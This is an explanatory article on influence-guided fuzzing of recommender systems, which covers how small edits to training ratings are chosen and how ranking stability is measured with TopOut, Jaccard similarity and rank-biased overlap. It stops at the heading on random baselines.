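# Fuzzing recommender systems: searching for small data changes that destabilise rankings

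## What does it mean to fuzz a recommender system?

A recommender system is software that ranks items for each user, using records of what people have rated, played or bought. Online shops, news sites and film services use recommender systems, and researchers have applied the same methods to less familiar tasks, such as proposing drugs that are safe to combine with a given prescription. Fuzzing is an automated way of testing software in which a tool generates many random, unexpected or deliberately steered inputs, runs the software on them and checks for failures. To fuzz a recommender system, a tester makes small changes to the records the system learned from, retrains it, and checks whether the ranked lists change more than such small edits warrant.

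The main study of the technique is *Evaluating Recommender System Stability with Influence-Guided Fuzzing*, a paper by Shriver, Elbaum and colleagues for the 2019 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They were concerned that users lose trust in a system whose recommendations change for no visible reason, and that the consequences could be more serious when the system recommends medicines.

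### From a table of ratings to a ranked list

The input is a table with one row per user and one column per item. A cell holds a rating if that user has rated that item, and most cells are empty. Shriver and colleagues used MovieLens 100K, a public dataset from 1998 in which 943 people rated 1,682 films on a scale from 1 to 5. Its 100,000 ratings fill about 6% of the table. Each filled cell is an interaction, which in other systems may be a play, a click or a purchase.

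The system is trained to fill in the missing ratings in this sparse table. *Robust Recommender System*, a survey by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), describes the goal as a model that predicts a rating for any user and item, with the smallest possible total error on the ratings already in the table. To make recommendations, the system scores the items a user has not yet rated, sorts them by score and keeps the first k as the user's top-k list. In the MovieLens experiments, k was 10.

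Models differ in how they compute scores. A user-based model finds people whose past ratings resemble yours and scores an item by how they rated it. An item-based model finds the items whose ratings most resemble that item's and scores it by how you rated them. Matrix factorisation assigns every user and every item a short list of numbers (25 of them in one model that Shriver and colleagues tested). It adjusts these numbers until the product of a user's list and an item's list comes close to the known rating, then uses the same products to predict the missing ratings. Sequential models predict the next item from the order in which a person has watched or bought things.

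In all four kinds, one person's data help to determine another person's list. Suppose, for example, that three users have rated films as follows, and that a user-based model finds the person most similar to Anna and recommends that person's favourite among the films new to Anna.

| | Alien | Brazil | Casablanca | Dune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 1 | | |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Clara | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

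Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two people's ratings. For the films both have rated, it multiplies their ratings film by film, adds up the products, and divides the total by the product of the lengths of the two rows of ratings (a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squares). Anna's similarity to Ben is 28 / (√26 × √34), or 0.94, and her similarity to Clara is 0.55. Ben is closer, so Anna's first recommendation is Casablanca. If Ben's rating of Alien changes from 5 to 1, his similarity to Anna falls to 0.50, below Clara's. Anna's first recommendation then becomes Dune, even though her own ratings and everyone's ratings of Casablanca and Dune are unchanged.

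Real systems average over many neighbours, but this does not always dampen such jumps. Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022) report in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* that leaving out a single interaction can drastically change every user's recommendations. Sorting makes the problem worse because the list has a fixed cutoff. If the tenth and eleventh films in a top-ten ranking have predicted ratings of 4.31 and 4.30, a shift of 0.02 in either score can replace the tenth film with the eleventh.

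### Fuzzing, and why a crash is the wrong signal

Fuzzing began as a student project that Barton Miller assigned to his graduate operating systems class in the autumn of 1988, according to UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, the web page of the group that started it. The idea came from a storm that struck while one of the researchers was logged on to his workstation from home by telephone. The rain put stray characters on the line, which kept crashing ordinary programs.

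*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989; published in *Communications of the ACM*, December 1990) turned the accident into an experiment. The researchers wrote a program, fuzz, that produces random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard tools on seven versions of UNIX. Between a quarter and a third of the tools failed on any given version. A tool failed if it crashed or hung and passed otherwise; the researchers did not check whether its output was correct. This crude rule was much of the method's appeal. Since nobody has to judge the output, a machine can run the test thousands of times unattended, and testers can compare results across quite different programs.

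Purely random input tends to test only the surface of a program, a weakness that *Advancing fuzzing with unbiased random generator and Feistel network-based mutations* (Bamohabbat Chafjiri, Legg and colleagues, 2026) describes as a lack of depth. Guided fuzzing uses some knowledge of the target. In its most common form, the fuzzer alters an input, runs the program, records which parts of the code ran, and uses that record to choose the next alteration.

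A recommender needs a different sign of failure. Given a table in which one person's ratings make no sense, it will still return ten films for each user, in order, and the lists will look normal. Nobody knows the correct ten films for a given person, so the lists can't be checked against a right answer. *FINEST* (Oh, 2024), which proposes a method for stabilising recommenders, names this lack of a reference ranking as one of the two main obstacles. The usual workaround is to use the system's own earlier lists as the reference. Software testers call a rule that separates a pass from a fail an oracle. A differential oracle compares two outputs of the same system, here the lists from before and after a change in the data.

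### The loop

Shriver and colleagues test a recommender as follows.

1. Train the algorithm on the original dataset, D.
2. Record R, the top-k lists of all users.
3. Apply a modification set to D, which gives a slightly different dataset, D′. A modification adds a rating to an empty cell, removes an existing rating, or changes the value of one.
4. Train the same algorithm afresh on D′ and record the new lists, R′.
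5. For each user, measure the distance between the old list and the new one, and average over all users. The system passes if the average lies below a threshold, δ.

The tester then goes back to step 3 with another modification set, for as long as time allows. The tester also chooses how to define distance, which can depend on the order of the list, the items that enter it, or only whether the former favourite has dropped out.

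Along with a score, the loop returns the modification set that caused each failure, so a developer can see which few ratings destabilised the rankings and then adjust the algorithm, clean the data or reconsider how often to retrain. However, attributing every difference between R and R′ to the modification set is valid only if a second training run on the unchanged D would produce the same lists.

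In the UNIX experiments, Miller and colleagues sent characters to a finished program and had their result when it stopped. When fuzzing a recommender system, the input is the training data, and each test run requires a complete retraining. Shriver and colleagues use D and R to estimate in advance which users, items, attributes or rating values drive the rankings, and modify those. They do not use the outcome of one retraining to choose the next set of modifications, as a fuzzer that learns from code coverage would. Anyone who reserves the word fuzzing for methods with such feedback might prefer to call this guided random testing, but the broader usage is common and Shriver and colleagues follow it.

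### Stability and accuracy

The loop measures how much the lists change, but not whether they get better or worse. O'Mahony and colleagues made this distinction in 2004, when they divided the robustness of a recommender into accuracy and stability. Here, accuracy means the quality of the recommendations after the data have changed, while stability means how little the recommendations differ from those before the change, whatever their quality.

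A recommender's accuracy and stability can vary independently. Suppose a user would enjoy any of fifty films. If a recommender offers ten of them on Monday and ten others on Tuesday, after a stranger has rated a documentary, it is as accurate as before but very unstable. A system that sends everybody the same list of old bestsellers is very stable but not very useful. Shriver and colleagues cite experiments by Adomavicius and Jingjing Zhang, from 2010 and 2012, which found that the stability of a recommender does not necessarily go with its accuracy. A team that tracks only prediction error could therefore miss instability altogether.

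Definitions in the literature blur the line, and a reader has to check which aspect a given result concerns. The survey by Zhang and colleagues speaks of robustness as the ability to give stable recommendations when part of the data is damaged. Its formal definition, however, concerns performance. Let D⁺ be the training data, D⁻ the data held back for testing, and Δ a disturbance of the training data. A recommender is robust if

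|f(D⁺) − f(D⁺ + Δ)| ≤ tolerance, for every Δ up to a given size,

where f(·) stands for the performance on D⁻ of the model trained on the data in brackets. A system can satisfy this condition while it replaces every item on every list, provided that the new lists score as well as the old ones.

Even studies of stability in the narrow sense differ in which data changes they allow. Adomavicius and Zhang considered only new ratings that agree completely with what the system had already predicted. This isolates the fault, because data that merely confirm the system's predictions give it no reason to revise them. Shriver and colleagues allow any small set of modifications, which covers more of what happens in practice but makes the results harder to judge. A rating that contradicts a prediction carries information, and a good recommender should respond to it. Some movement in the output is therefore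 legitimate, and it counts as a fault only when it is out of proportion to the change in the data.

### Why trying everything fails

On this view, a recommender system is unstable if some small set of data changes has an outsized effect on its rankings. One example is enough to prove instability, but to prove stability a tester would have to rule out every possible small set of changes, and there are too many to check.

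The smallest case is adding a single rating. The MovieLens 100K table has 943 × 1,682 = 1,586,126 cells, of which 1,486,126 are empty. Each empty cell could receive any of five values, so there are about 7.4 million possible additions. (Shriver and colleagues give 8 million, a rounded figure that also counts the filled cells.) They report that training on this dataset took over two minutes. At two minutes each, 7.4 million retrainings would take one machine about 28 years.

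The retrainings are independent, so a thousand machines could finish them in about ten days, and a well-funded team might think that worth doing once. But there are roughly 28 trillion pairs of additions, and testing them all would keep the same machines busy for some 100,000 years. In general, Shriver and colleagues put the number of ways to add k ratings at 10 to the power 6k or more, and MovieLens 100K is tiny beside datasets that hold hundreds of millions of records. Oh faces the same obstacle in defence, where it is difficult to guarantee stable lists under all possible changes to the training data.

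Random sampling takes far less time than trying every addition, but its results are misleading. If, say, 100 of the 7.4 million additions would upset the lists badly, a tester who tries 1,000 at random, which takes about 33 hours, has little more than a 1% chance of hitting even one, and will most likely report that the system is stable. Shriver and colleagues guide their search for this reason, warning that naive random testing probably overestimates stability.

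### What a tester needs beforehand

The method requires read and write access to the recommender's full training dataset. Developers and in-house testers normally have this access, but outside auditors and journalists, who see only the lists on the screen, do not, so they cannot run the loop. The algorithm itself may remain a black box, because the tester needs only its training data and output.

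The modifications must also be realistic, meaning that they could occur while the system is in use. Additions, removals and alterations are all easily realistic as kinds of change, since people rate new things every day. Zhang and colleagues give accidental clicks and presents bought for somebody else as everyday sources of misleading records. It is harder to judge whether a particular modification set is realistic. A hundred extra ratings are only 0.1% of MovieLens 100K and would look like an ordinary day's traffic if they were spread over the whole table. If they all went to one user with an average record, they would roughly double it, since the mean is 106 ratings per person.

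Finally, someone has to decide how much change is tolerable. This threshold, δ, has no general value because it depends on the domain, the application and even the dataset. Shriver and colleagues suggest that developers try a range of thresholds on the first version of a system, choose a baseline, and hold later versions to it. That would catch a recommender that has become less stable, but it would not show that the first version was stable enough. In their own experiments, they don't set a value for δ. They compare how much guided and random modifications change the rankings, so their results show which search methods cause more change, but not whether any of the recommenders should have failed.

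## How is instability in a ranking measured?

The differential oracle at the end of the loop has three parts, and the tester chooses each of them: a distance between a user's old and new lists, an aggregate that combines the distances of all users into one number, and a threshold for that number. Shriver and colleagues use a rule of the form

aggregate{ distance(Rᵤ, R′ᵤ) for every user u } < δ,

where Rᵤ and R′ᵤ are user u's old and new lists.

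Most of the difficulty lies in choosing how to measure the distance between two rankings. Suppose a user's top five items change from (a, b, c, d, e) to (b, a, c, f, d) after retraining. The first two items swap places, d drops from fourth to fifth, and f replaces e in the top five. Whether this counts as a small or large change depends on the distance measure.

### TopOut and Jaccard similarity

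Shriver and colleagues introduced a measure called TopOut, which tracks only the item that ranked first before the change:

TopOut = 1 if the old first-ranked item is missing from the new top-k list, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, item a has only dropped to second place, so TopOut is 0. Averaged over all users, TopOut is the share of users whose first recommendation has dropped out of the list, which is easy to explain. Shriver and colleagues assume that the first item is among the hardest to dislodge, so losing it signals a significant change. This is reasonable when the first item scores well above the rest. If the predicted ratings are close together, the first and eleventh films may be only a few hundredths of a star apart, and then the first is not much harder to dislodge than the tenth.

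TopOut does not measure changes to the other items. A system could replace nine of a user's ten films and still score 0, as long as the film originally ranked first stayed anywhere on the list. The result also depends on k. If the system in the example displayed one item instead of five, TopOut would be 1. Finally, a recommender that ranks only unrated items will drop a user's first-ranked film as soon as a modification adds that user's rating of it. TopOut counts this as instability although the system is working as designed, so this trivial case should be excluded.

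Jaccard similarity compares the two lists as sets. It divides the number of items they share by the number of distinct items in both:

Jaccard(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|.

The example lists share four items (a, b, c and d) and contain six distinct ones, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. An oracle requires a distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, here 0.33. Two top-k lists with m items in common have a similarity of m / (2k − m), so similarity does not fall linearly with the number of replacements. Replacing one film in a list of ten gives a similarity of 0.82, and replacing five gives 0.33.

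Jaccard similarity ignores order, so a list and its reverse get a score of 1. That may be acceptable for a shop that shows ten products in a grid, but not for a voice assistant that reads out only the first result.

Shriver and colleagues also calculated Jaccard similarity and another measure, AOD, but published only the TopOut results because the others were similar. Measures that give similar results on average over many retrainings can still give different results for a particular list.

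### Rank-biased overlap

A measure that takes order into account must handle items that appear on only one list. Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for comparing rankings, is based on how many pairs of items stand in the same order in both. As Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023) point out in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, it assumes that both rankings contain the same items. Top-k lists often contain different items.

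In *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for comparing lists that have only some items in common, such as the results that different search engines return for the same query. They also wanted the measure to give high ranks more weight than low ones and to behave consistently as more of each list is compared.

RBO starts from the agreement at each depth. Let A(j) be the number of items that appear in the first j places of both lists, divided by j. Then

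RBO = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p·A(2) + p²·A(3) + …],

where p is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester picks. With p = 0.9, the calculation for the example is as follows.

| Depth j | First j items, old list | First j items, new list | Agreement A(j) | Weight 0.9ʲ⁻¹ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | a, b | b, a | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | a, b, c | b, a, c | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
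| 4 | a, b, c, d | b, a, c, f | 0.75 | 0.729 | 0.547 |
| 5 | a, b, c, d, e | b, a, c, f, d | 0.8 | 0.656 | 0.525 |

The products add up to 2.782. Multiplied by 1 − p, which is 0.1, this gives an RBO of 0.278.

The value of p determines how quickly the weights decline with depth. As *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) explains, only the first item counts when p approaches 0, while the weights become nearly equal as p approaches 1. With p = 0.9, the first ten depths carry 65% of the total weight. *Finding Influential Bloggers* (2015) compared rankings using RBO with p = 0.85, which puts 80% of the weight on the first ten depths. A tester should match p to how far down the list people look, and report the value.

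A simpler related measure, average overlap, is the plain mean of the agreements, which is 0.71 for the example. Betello and colleagues object that this average can rise when agreement falls. In the table, agreement drops from 1 to 0.75 at the fourth depth, but the average overlap rises from 0.67 to 0.69 because 0.75 is still above the average for the first three depths.

RBO can also be misleading when items have equal scores. A recommender that caps its predictions at five stars may give several films exactly 5.0 and then order them by an arbitrary rule, such as by ID number. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, define three variants of RBO for different meanings of a tie and show that their scores can differ substantially from those of the original measure. For a recommender, this matters most at the top of the list. If a and b were tied and the only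 change in the example were that they swapped places, RBO would drop by about a quarter from its maximum, even though the system's scores for both items had not changed.

### Why identical lists score 0.41

An RBO of 0.278 looks like a sign of severe disruption, but the maximum for two five-item lists is not 1. If the lists are identical, the agreement is 1 at every depth, and the sum over k places is

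(1 − p) × (1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ⁻¹) = 1 − pᵏ.

Multiplying out the brackets gives the right-hand side, because every power of p between the first term and the last cancels. With p = 0.9, the ceiling is 0.41 for five items, 0.65 for ten and 0.88 for twenty.

The missing part, pᵏ, is the weight that RBO assigns to positions below the end of the list. This makes sense for search results that continue for many pages, because two engines that agree on the first five results may disagree on the next fifty. *Assessing top-$k$ preferences* (2020) recommends continuing the sum until the weights are close to zero. With p = 0.9, the weight first falls below 0.01 at depth 45, well beyond the end of a top-ten list.

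For lists of fixed length, Betello and colleagues propose Finite Rank-Biased Overlap (Finite RBO), which rescales the score so that it runs from 0 to 1:

Finite RBO = (RBO − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

The maximum is 1 − pᵏ. The minimum is 0 if the catalogue has at least 2k items, since two lists can then have nothing in common. In a smaller catalogue the lists must overlap, so two lists of six drawn from ten items share at least two. Betello and colleagues derive a formula for this case, but it sums over the whole catalogue, so it holds only for lists that rank every item. Real catalogues are far larger than 2k, so the correction reduces to dividing by 1 − pᵏ. For the example, this gives 0.278 / 0.410 = 0.68.

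Another variant of RBO extrapolates by assuming that the agreement at the last visible depth, here 0.8, continues indefinitely. This adds 0.8 × 0.9⁵ to the score, giving 0.75. The same pair of lists can thus have an RBO of 0.28, 0.68 or 0.75 with the same p, so a published score means little without the version used. Comparisons within a single study are safer, because dividing every score by the same constant does not change which of two systems is more stable, provided that k and p are the same for both.

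The next table applies the measures to five possible successors of the list (a, b, c, d, e), with p = 0.9.

| New list | TopOut | Jaccard | RBO | Finite RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e (no change) | 0 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| b, a, c, f, d (the example) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| b, c, d, e, f (first item lost) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| e, d, c, b, a (order reversed) | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
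| f, g, h, i, a (only the first item kept, in last place) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

TopOut detects a problem only in the third row, although the fifth list has changed far more. Jaccard similarity is the same for the second and third rows and doesn't detect the reversal. Finite RBO has a different value for each of the five lists, but a value such as 0.50 doesn't show whether items have left the list or only moved within it. A tester can tell these cases apart by also reporting Jaccard similarity.

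### Rank List Sensitivity and the score of two random orderings

Oh and colleagues combine these similarities into a measure for a whole system, Rank List Sensitivity. It is the average similarity between the lists from the model trained on the original data and the corresponding lists from the model trained on the modified data:

Rank List Sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ similarity(old list, new list), over N pairs of lists.

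The similarity can be either RBO or top-k Jaccard. The name Rank List Sensitivity is misleading, because a high score means that the lists have barely changed, so a model that scores 0.95 is stable and one that scores 0.2 is not. To use the measure in a differential oracle, a tester has to subtract it from 1 or reverse the inequality.

To help readers interpret the RBO version, Oh and colleagues note that two random orderings score about 0.5. This does not follow from the formula with p = 0.9. Take two random orderings of the same n items. Any item in the first j places of one has a probability of j/n of being in the first j places of the other, so the expected agreement at depth j is j/n. For a large catalogue, the weighted sum is then

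(1 − p) × Σ pʲ⁻¹ × (j/n) ≈ 1 / (n(1 − p)) = 10/n.

For the 1,682 films of MovieLens 100K, the expected score is 0.006. It peaks at about 0.32, for 16 items, so a small catalogue would not explain the figure that Oh and colleagues give either. Their figure is the one for unweighted average overlap, the plain average of the agreements. Its expected value is (n + 1)/(2n), which is almost exactly 0.5 for any large n.

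The instructions published with their code list nine adjustable settings, including the number of training epochs and the batch size, but none for p. We can therefore only infer from the arithmetic that they calculated average overlap, or used a p so close to 1 that it made no practical difference. This mistake would be easy to make, because some RBO software returns the plain average unless the user specifies p.

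The same score means very different things under the two readings. If p was 0.9, unrelated lists score almost 0, and a score of 0.5 means that the top of the ranking has largely stayed the same. If the weights were flat, a score of 0.5 means that the new ranking is no closer to the old one than a random shuffle of the catalogue would be. The scale would also not start at 0, since a complete reversal scores about 0.31 (1 − ln 2, for a large catalogue). Flat weights would also make the measure nearly insensitive to changes in what users see. In a ranking of 1,682 films, agreement over the first ten depths would make up 0.6% of the total weight, so most of the score would come from films that no one is ever shown.

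Comparisons between the models and methods in their study hold under either reading, provided that the setting was the same throughout. Absolute claims, such as how much a single changed interaction reorders everyone's list, depend on which reading is right. Their RBO scores are also not directly comparable with those of Betello and colleagues, who compute Rank List Sensitivity with Finite RBO on top-20 lists.

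### Adding only ratings that the system predicted

All the measures so far compare lists and allow any kind of modification to the data. An older definition, from Adomavicius and Zhang's 2012 workshop paper *Iterative Smoothing Technique for Improving Stability of Recommender Systems*, compares predicted ratings and allows only the addition of ratings that match the system's own predictions.

Suppose that a system predicts that Anna will give one film 4 stars and another 3.5. She watches the first film and gives it 4 stars. If the system now predicts 2.9 stars for the second film, Adomavicius and Zhang regard its original predictions as inconsistent with each other. They measure this inconsistency in two phases:

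1. Train the algorithm on the known ratings and predict all the unknown ones. Call these predictions P₁.
2. Add a random subset of P₁ to the data as if users had really given those ratings, train the same algorithm again, and predict the ratings that are still unknown. Call these predictions P₂.

The result is the root mean squared shift (RMSS), taken over the N combinations of user and item that received a prediction in both phases:

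RMSS = √( Σ (P₁ − P₂)² / N ).

For user-based recommenders, the reported RMSS is up to 0.47 stars on Netflix data, where the lowest and highest ratings are four stars apart. Squaring gives large shifts extra weight, so the ordinary average shift can't be larger than 0.47 and is probably smaller, although the 0.47 figure is described as the average.

A predictor that assigns every new item the average of the user's past ratings is perfectly stable by this definition. If Anna's average is 3.6, all her predictions are 3.6, and adding more ratings of 3.6 doesn't change the average, so RMSS is 0. But every film on her list is tied, so the order of her recommendations depends entirely on how the software breaks ties.

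In ordinary systems too, RMSS can fail to reflect how stable a list is. If every prediction rises by half a star, RMSS is 0.5 but no list changes. If the tenth and eleventh films have almost equal predicted ratings, a shift too small to affect RMSS can swap them. The later paper *Classification, Ranking, and Top-K Stability of Recommendation Algorithms* addresses this by extending the definition of stability to three other uses of a recommender. Classification stability concerns whether the system still classes the same items as relevant. If the dividing line is 3.5 stars, a shift from 3.4 to 3.6 matters, but a larger shift from 4.0 to 4.9 does not. Ranking stability concerns the relative order of the items, and top-k stability concerns the k items the system ranks highest.

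As a control, a fuzzing tool could add ratings to the same cells in two separate runs, first with random values and then with the values the system predicted, and compare the effects on the ranking. Movement in the second run can't be a response to surprising information. However, the ratings in that run are artificial, because predictions are usually fractions such as 3.72, which users of a five-star scale can't enter. A system trained on clicks or purchases may not predict ratings at all.

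### Setting a threshold from past versions

If there is no accepted standard for δ, a team can run the same test on several past releases and look at the spread of the scores. Suppose six releases had an average TopOut between 0.021 and 0.034 when the tester changed 100 ratings. The team might then set δ at 0.035. A new release that scores 0.09 would fail, and the developers could start by examining the modification sets responsible.

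Six releases provide little data for setting a limit. If the system is unchanged and the scores vary only by chance, the seventh release has a one in seven probability of scoring higher than all six before it. A limit just above the old maximum will therefore raise some false alarms. Running more modification sets on each release narrows the spread of scores and makes the comparison fairer.

The limit also has to stay fixed. If the team compares each release only with its predecessor and tolerates a 10% increase, instability can double in eight releases without any release failing the test. The list length, the distance, the number of modification sets and the method of choosing them must stay the same too. A better search will find more instability in an unchanged system, so a team that upgrades its fuzzing tool has to measure the old releases again.

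A ranking is unstable if it changes out of proportion to the edit, but the inequality has no term for the size of the edit, so a team that tests with 1, 10 and 100 modifications needs three thresholds. The team also needs to know how much the lists change when the data do not. Betello and colleagues measure this by training each model twice on the same data with different random seeds. If the threshold δ were below the resulting distance, every release would fail.

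### What an average hides

The remaining choice is how to aggregate the distances across users. Shriver and colleagues take the average over all users, but the same average can describe very different situations. Two possible outcomes for the 943 users of MovieLens 100K illustrate this, using top-ten lists and a distance of 1 minus Jaccard similarity.

- 209 users have one film replaced, which is a distance of 2/11 each. Everyone else's list stays the same.
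- 38 users have all ten films replaced, which is a distance of 1 each. Everyone else's list stays the same.

In both cases the distances add up to 38 and average 0.04, so both systems pass a threshold of 0.05. The people in the first group may not notice any change, while the 38 in the second have lost all their recommendations. If those 38 have unusual tastes or few ratings, the same users might suffer every time.

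Some of the other aggregates the rule allows are no better. The 95th percentile, the distance that 95% of users do not exceed, is 0.18 for the first outcome and 0 for the second, where only 4% of users are affected. It therefore makes the worse outcome look perfectly stable. The maximum does detect the second outcome, but a single user can determine it, and that may be the user whose ratings the tester altered. A more informative report would give the average together with the share of users whose distance exceeds a fixed limit, and would count users with altered ratings separately. With TopOut, the average is already a share of users, but it doesn't show which users they are.

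Shriver and colleagues also average over modification sets, and each of their published results is the mean of 100 sets. This is a fair way to compare search methods, but it can hide the rare destabilising set that a tester is looking for. If 99 sets have no effect and one removes the first recommendation of half the users, the mean TopOut is only 0.005. For a pass or fail decision, the tester should apply the threshold to each set separately.

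## How does influence-guided fuzzing choose what to change?

Shriver and colleagues decide which ratings to modify by using an influence model, their term for an estimate of which parts of the data drive the rankings.

Every recommender algorithm assumes something about influence, for example that people with similar ratings should affect each other's recommendations. Training turns these assumptions into internal data structures that are hard to access and interpret. Shriver and colleagues conjecture that a tester can estimate influence without inspecting those structures. If the films recommended to other people are often ones that a particular user has rated, that user's ratings probably influenced those recommendations. Measuring this overlap requires only the training data and the recommendation lists.

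In *Power of the Few*, Eskandanian, Sonboli and Mobasher (2019) also treat influence as uneven, observing that a small number of users may have a large impact on everyone else's recommendations, whether they intend it or not. A guided search needs this unevenness to choose which data to change.

The method comes from Shriver's (2018) master's thesis at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, *Assessing the Quality and Stability of Recommender Systems*. The thesis also presents a way to describe a recommender's behaviour through logical properties of its users, items, ratings and rankings. Both methods work from outside the algorithm.

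### Four influence functions

An influence function assigns a score to each user, item, attribute or rating value. In the formulas below, Rᵤ is user u's top-k list, and vertical bars around a set give its size.

**User influence** is the number of people who have at least one film on their list that user u has rated:

I(u) = |{ v : u has rated at least one item in Rᵥ }|.

The function ignores the rating itself, so a user who gave a film one star gets as much credit for its appearance on other users' lists as one who gave it five. It also has a maximum, which is 942 on MovieLens 100K because that is the number of other users a person can influence. Someone who has rated several hundred popular films may well come close to that, so several users could tie or nearly tie for first place.

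**Item influence** is the number of users who have rated item i and receive at least one recommendation of any kind:

I(i) = |{ u : Rᵤ is not empty and u has rated i }|.

In the experiments, every user received a list, so the condition about Rᵤ was always true and the function only counted each film's ratings. This count measures popularity and does not depend on what the system recommends.

**Attribute influence** concerns features such as a film's genre. It counts the places on all users' lists that hold an item with attribute a:

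I(a) = |{ (u, i) : i is in Rᵤ and i has attribute a }|.

The 943 lists of ten films have 9,430 places in total. A film that is both a comedy and a romance counts towards both genres each time it appears.

**Rating influence** is the least intuitive of the four, as Shriver and colleagues acknowledge. It counts the recommended items whose average rating lies close to a value r:

I(r) = |{ i : i is in Rᵤ for some u, and |r − average rating of i| ≤ ε }|.

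If many recommended films average about four stars, then 4 is an influential value. A film counts towards a value r if its average is within ε of r, and Shriver and colleagues set ε to 0.05. Since r takes whole-star values, a film that averages 3.5 counts towards none of them.

Each of the four functions scores one kind of thing, such as users. The general definition also allows combinations, which Shriver and colleagues name as future work. A function of both user and item could score individual ratings, whereas user influence determines only whose ratings to change, and the fuzzer then picks among those ratings at random.

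### A worked example

This example has four users, five films and one-film recommendation lists. For each user, the recommender uses the cosine similarity from the earlier example to find the most similar person who has rated a film new to that user. It then recommends that person's favourite among the new films.

| | Jaws | Kes | Laura | Metropolis | Network | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
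| Eva | 5 | 1 | | | | Laura |
| Finn | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | | Network |
| Grace | 2 | 5 | | 5 | 4 | Laura |
| Hugo | 1 | 4 | | | 5 | Metropolis |

Finn's influence is the number of people whose recommended film, shown in the last column, he has rated. He has rated Laura, which is recommended to Eva and Grace, and Metropolis, which is recommended to Hugo, so his score is 3. Grace scores 2 (for Finn and Hugo), Hugo scores 1 (for Finn), and Eva scores 0 because nobody is recommended Jaws or Kes. Finn is the most influential user, although Grace has rated just as many films.

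One of Finn's three points, the one for Hugo, is undeserved. Hugo's recommendation comes from Grace, who gave Metropolis five stars and is much closer to him in taste than Finn is (0.97 against 0.71). Finn gave the film two stars, but he still gets the point because the function checks only whether he has rated it.

The next step is to add one rating for Finn. Network is the only film he has not rated, so the new rating goes there, with a random value. If that value is 5, then after retraining Network is Finn's favourite among the films new to Eva, and it replaces Laura as her recommendation. Finn's own list also changes, but only because he has now rated every film, the trivial case that a tester should exclude.

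To test a removal, the fuzzer goes back to the original table and deletes one of Finn's four ratings at random. If it deletes his rating of Laura, Eva is recommended Metropolis instead, and Grace gets no recommendation because nobody else has rated the one film she hasn't seen. If it deletes his rating of Metropolis, only Finn's own list changes. The fuzzer uses influence to choose whose ratings to change, but the result still depends largely on which rating it happens to pick.

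The other functions can give surprising results on the same table. By item influence, Laura is the least influential film because it has only one rating, yet the system recommends it more often than any other film. By rating influence, the top value is 4, but only because of Laura. Metropolis averages 3.5 and Network 4.5, so neither counts.

Shriver and colleagues describe user influence in two ways, which matters for anyone reimplementing it. Their formula counts people, as above, but their introduction counts the user's rated items that appear on other people's lists. By the second count, Finn and Grace tie at 2.

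### From scores to modifications

Shriver and colleagues defined six heuristics for turning influence scores into modifications, each with a three-letter name. The first letter gives the type of modification (A for add, R for remove, C for change). The second shows whether the heuristic targets the most (M) or least (L) influential case, and the third gives the kind of influence (U for user, I for item, A for attribute, R for rating value).

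| Name | Target | Modification | Why the rankings might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMU | Most influential user | Add random values for random items this user has not rated | New items may reach many other lists, or old ones may drop off |
| RMU | Most influential user | Remove random ratings by this user | The user loses influence over other people's lists |
| CMU | Most influential user | Change random ratings by this user to the lowest value | Items this user rated well may lose their places |
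| ALI | Least influential item | Add random values from random users | An obscure item may become influential |
| AMR | Most influential rating value | Add random values from random users to random items that average within 0.05 of it | The items' averages move away from the influential value |
| AMA | Item with the most influential attributes | Add the lowest value from random users | The attributes lose influence, which affects other items that share them |

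This naming scheme allows 24 combinations, but there are only six heuristics. Four of them add ratings and differ in the kind of influence. AMU, RMU and CMU all target the same user and differ in the type of modification. The missing combinations include removing or changing ratings of an influential item.

ALI is the only method that targets films with very few ratings. In a set of 100 additions, all 100 go to one of the films with the fewest ratings in the catalogue. The average film in MovieLens 100K has 59 ratings, so this tiny change to the dataset gives a film that almost nobody had rated more ratings than most others have.

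AMA needs an extra step, because a film can have several genres. Adding up the raw influence of each genre would favour films with many labels, since a further label can never lower the total. Shriver and colleagues therefore replace the raw score with a weight based on rank:

weight(a) = 2 × (number of attributes no more influential than a) − (number of all attributes).

If five genres differ in influence, their weights from least to most influential are −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. A film in the two most influential genres gets 8, while a film in the most and least influential genres gets 2, less than it would get for the most influential genre alone. The heuristic gives one-star ratings to the film with the highest total. Of the four algorithms tested, only the hybrid model LightFM could pass the effect on to other films of the same genre, because it alone learns from item attributes as well as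 ratings.

AMR assumes that a recommender is less likely to recommend an item once the item's average rating moves away from the influential value. For two of the four recommenders, the most influential value was at one end of the scale, where any success AMR has may come mainly from finding films with very few ratings. A film can average between 4.95 and 5 only if all its ratings are fives or if it has at least 20 ratings, nearly all of them fives, so most films in that range will have just a few ratings. One new one-star rating lowers the average of a film with a single five-star rating from 5 to 3, but it lowers the average of a film with 200 ratings only from 4 to 3.985. A tester could check this explanation by adding ratings to random films that have only one or two, whatever their average.

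AMR also had an advantage over the other heuristics because Shriver and colleagues tuned ε. They tried several values and kept 0.05 because it generally produced the most instability. They report no separate dataset for this choice, so AMR's results probably benefit somewhat from the tuning.

### The random baselines

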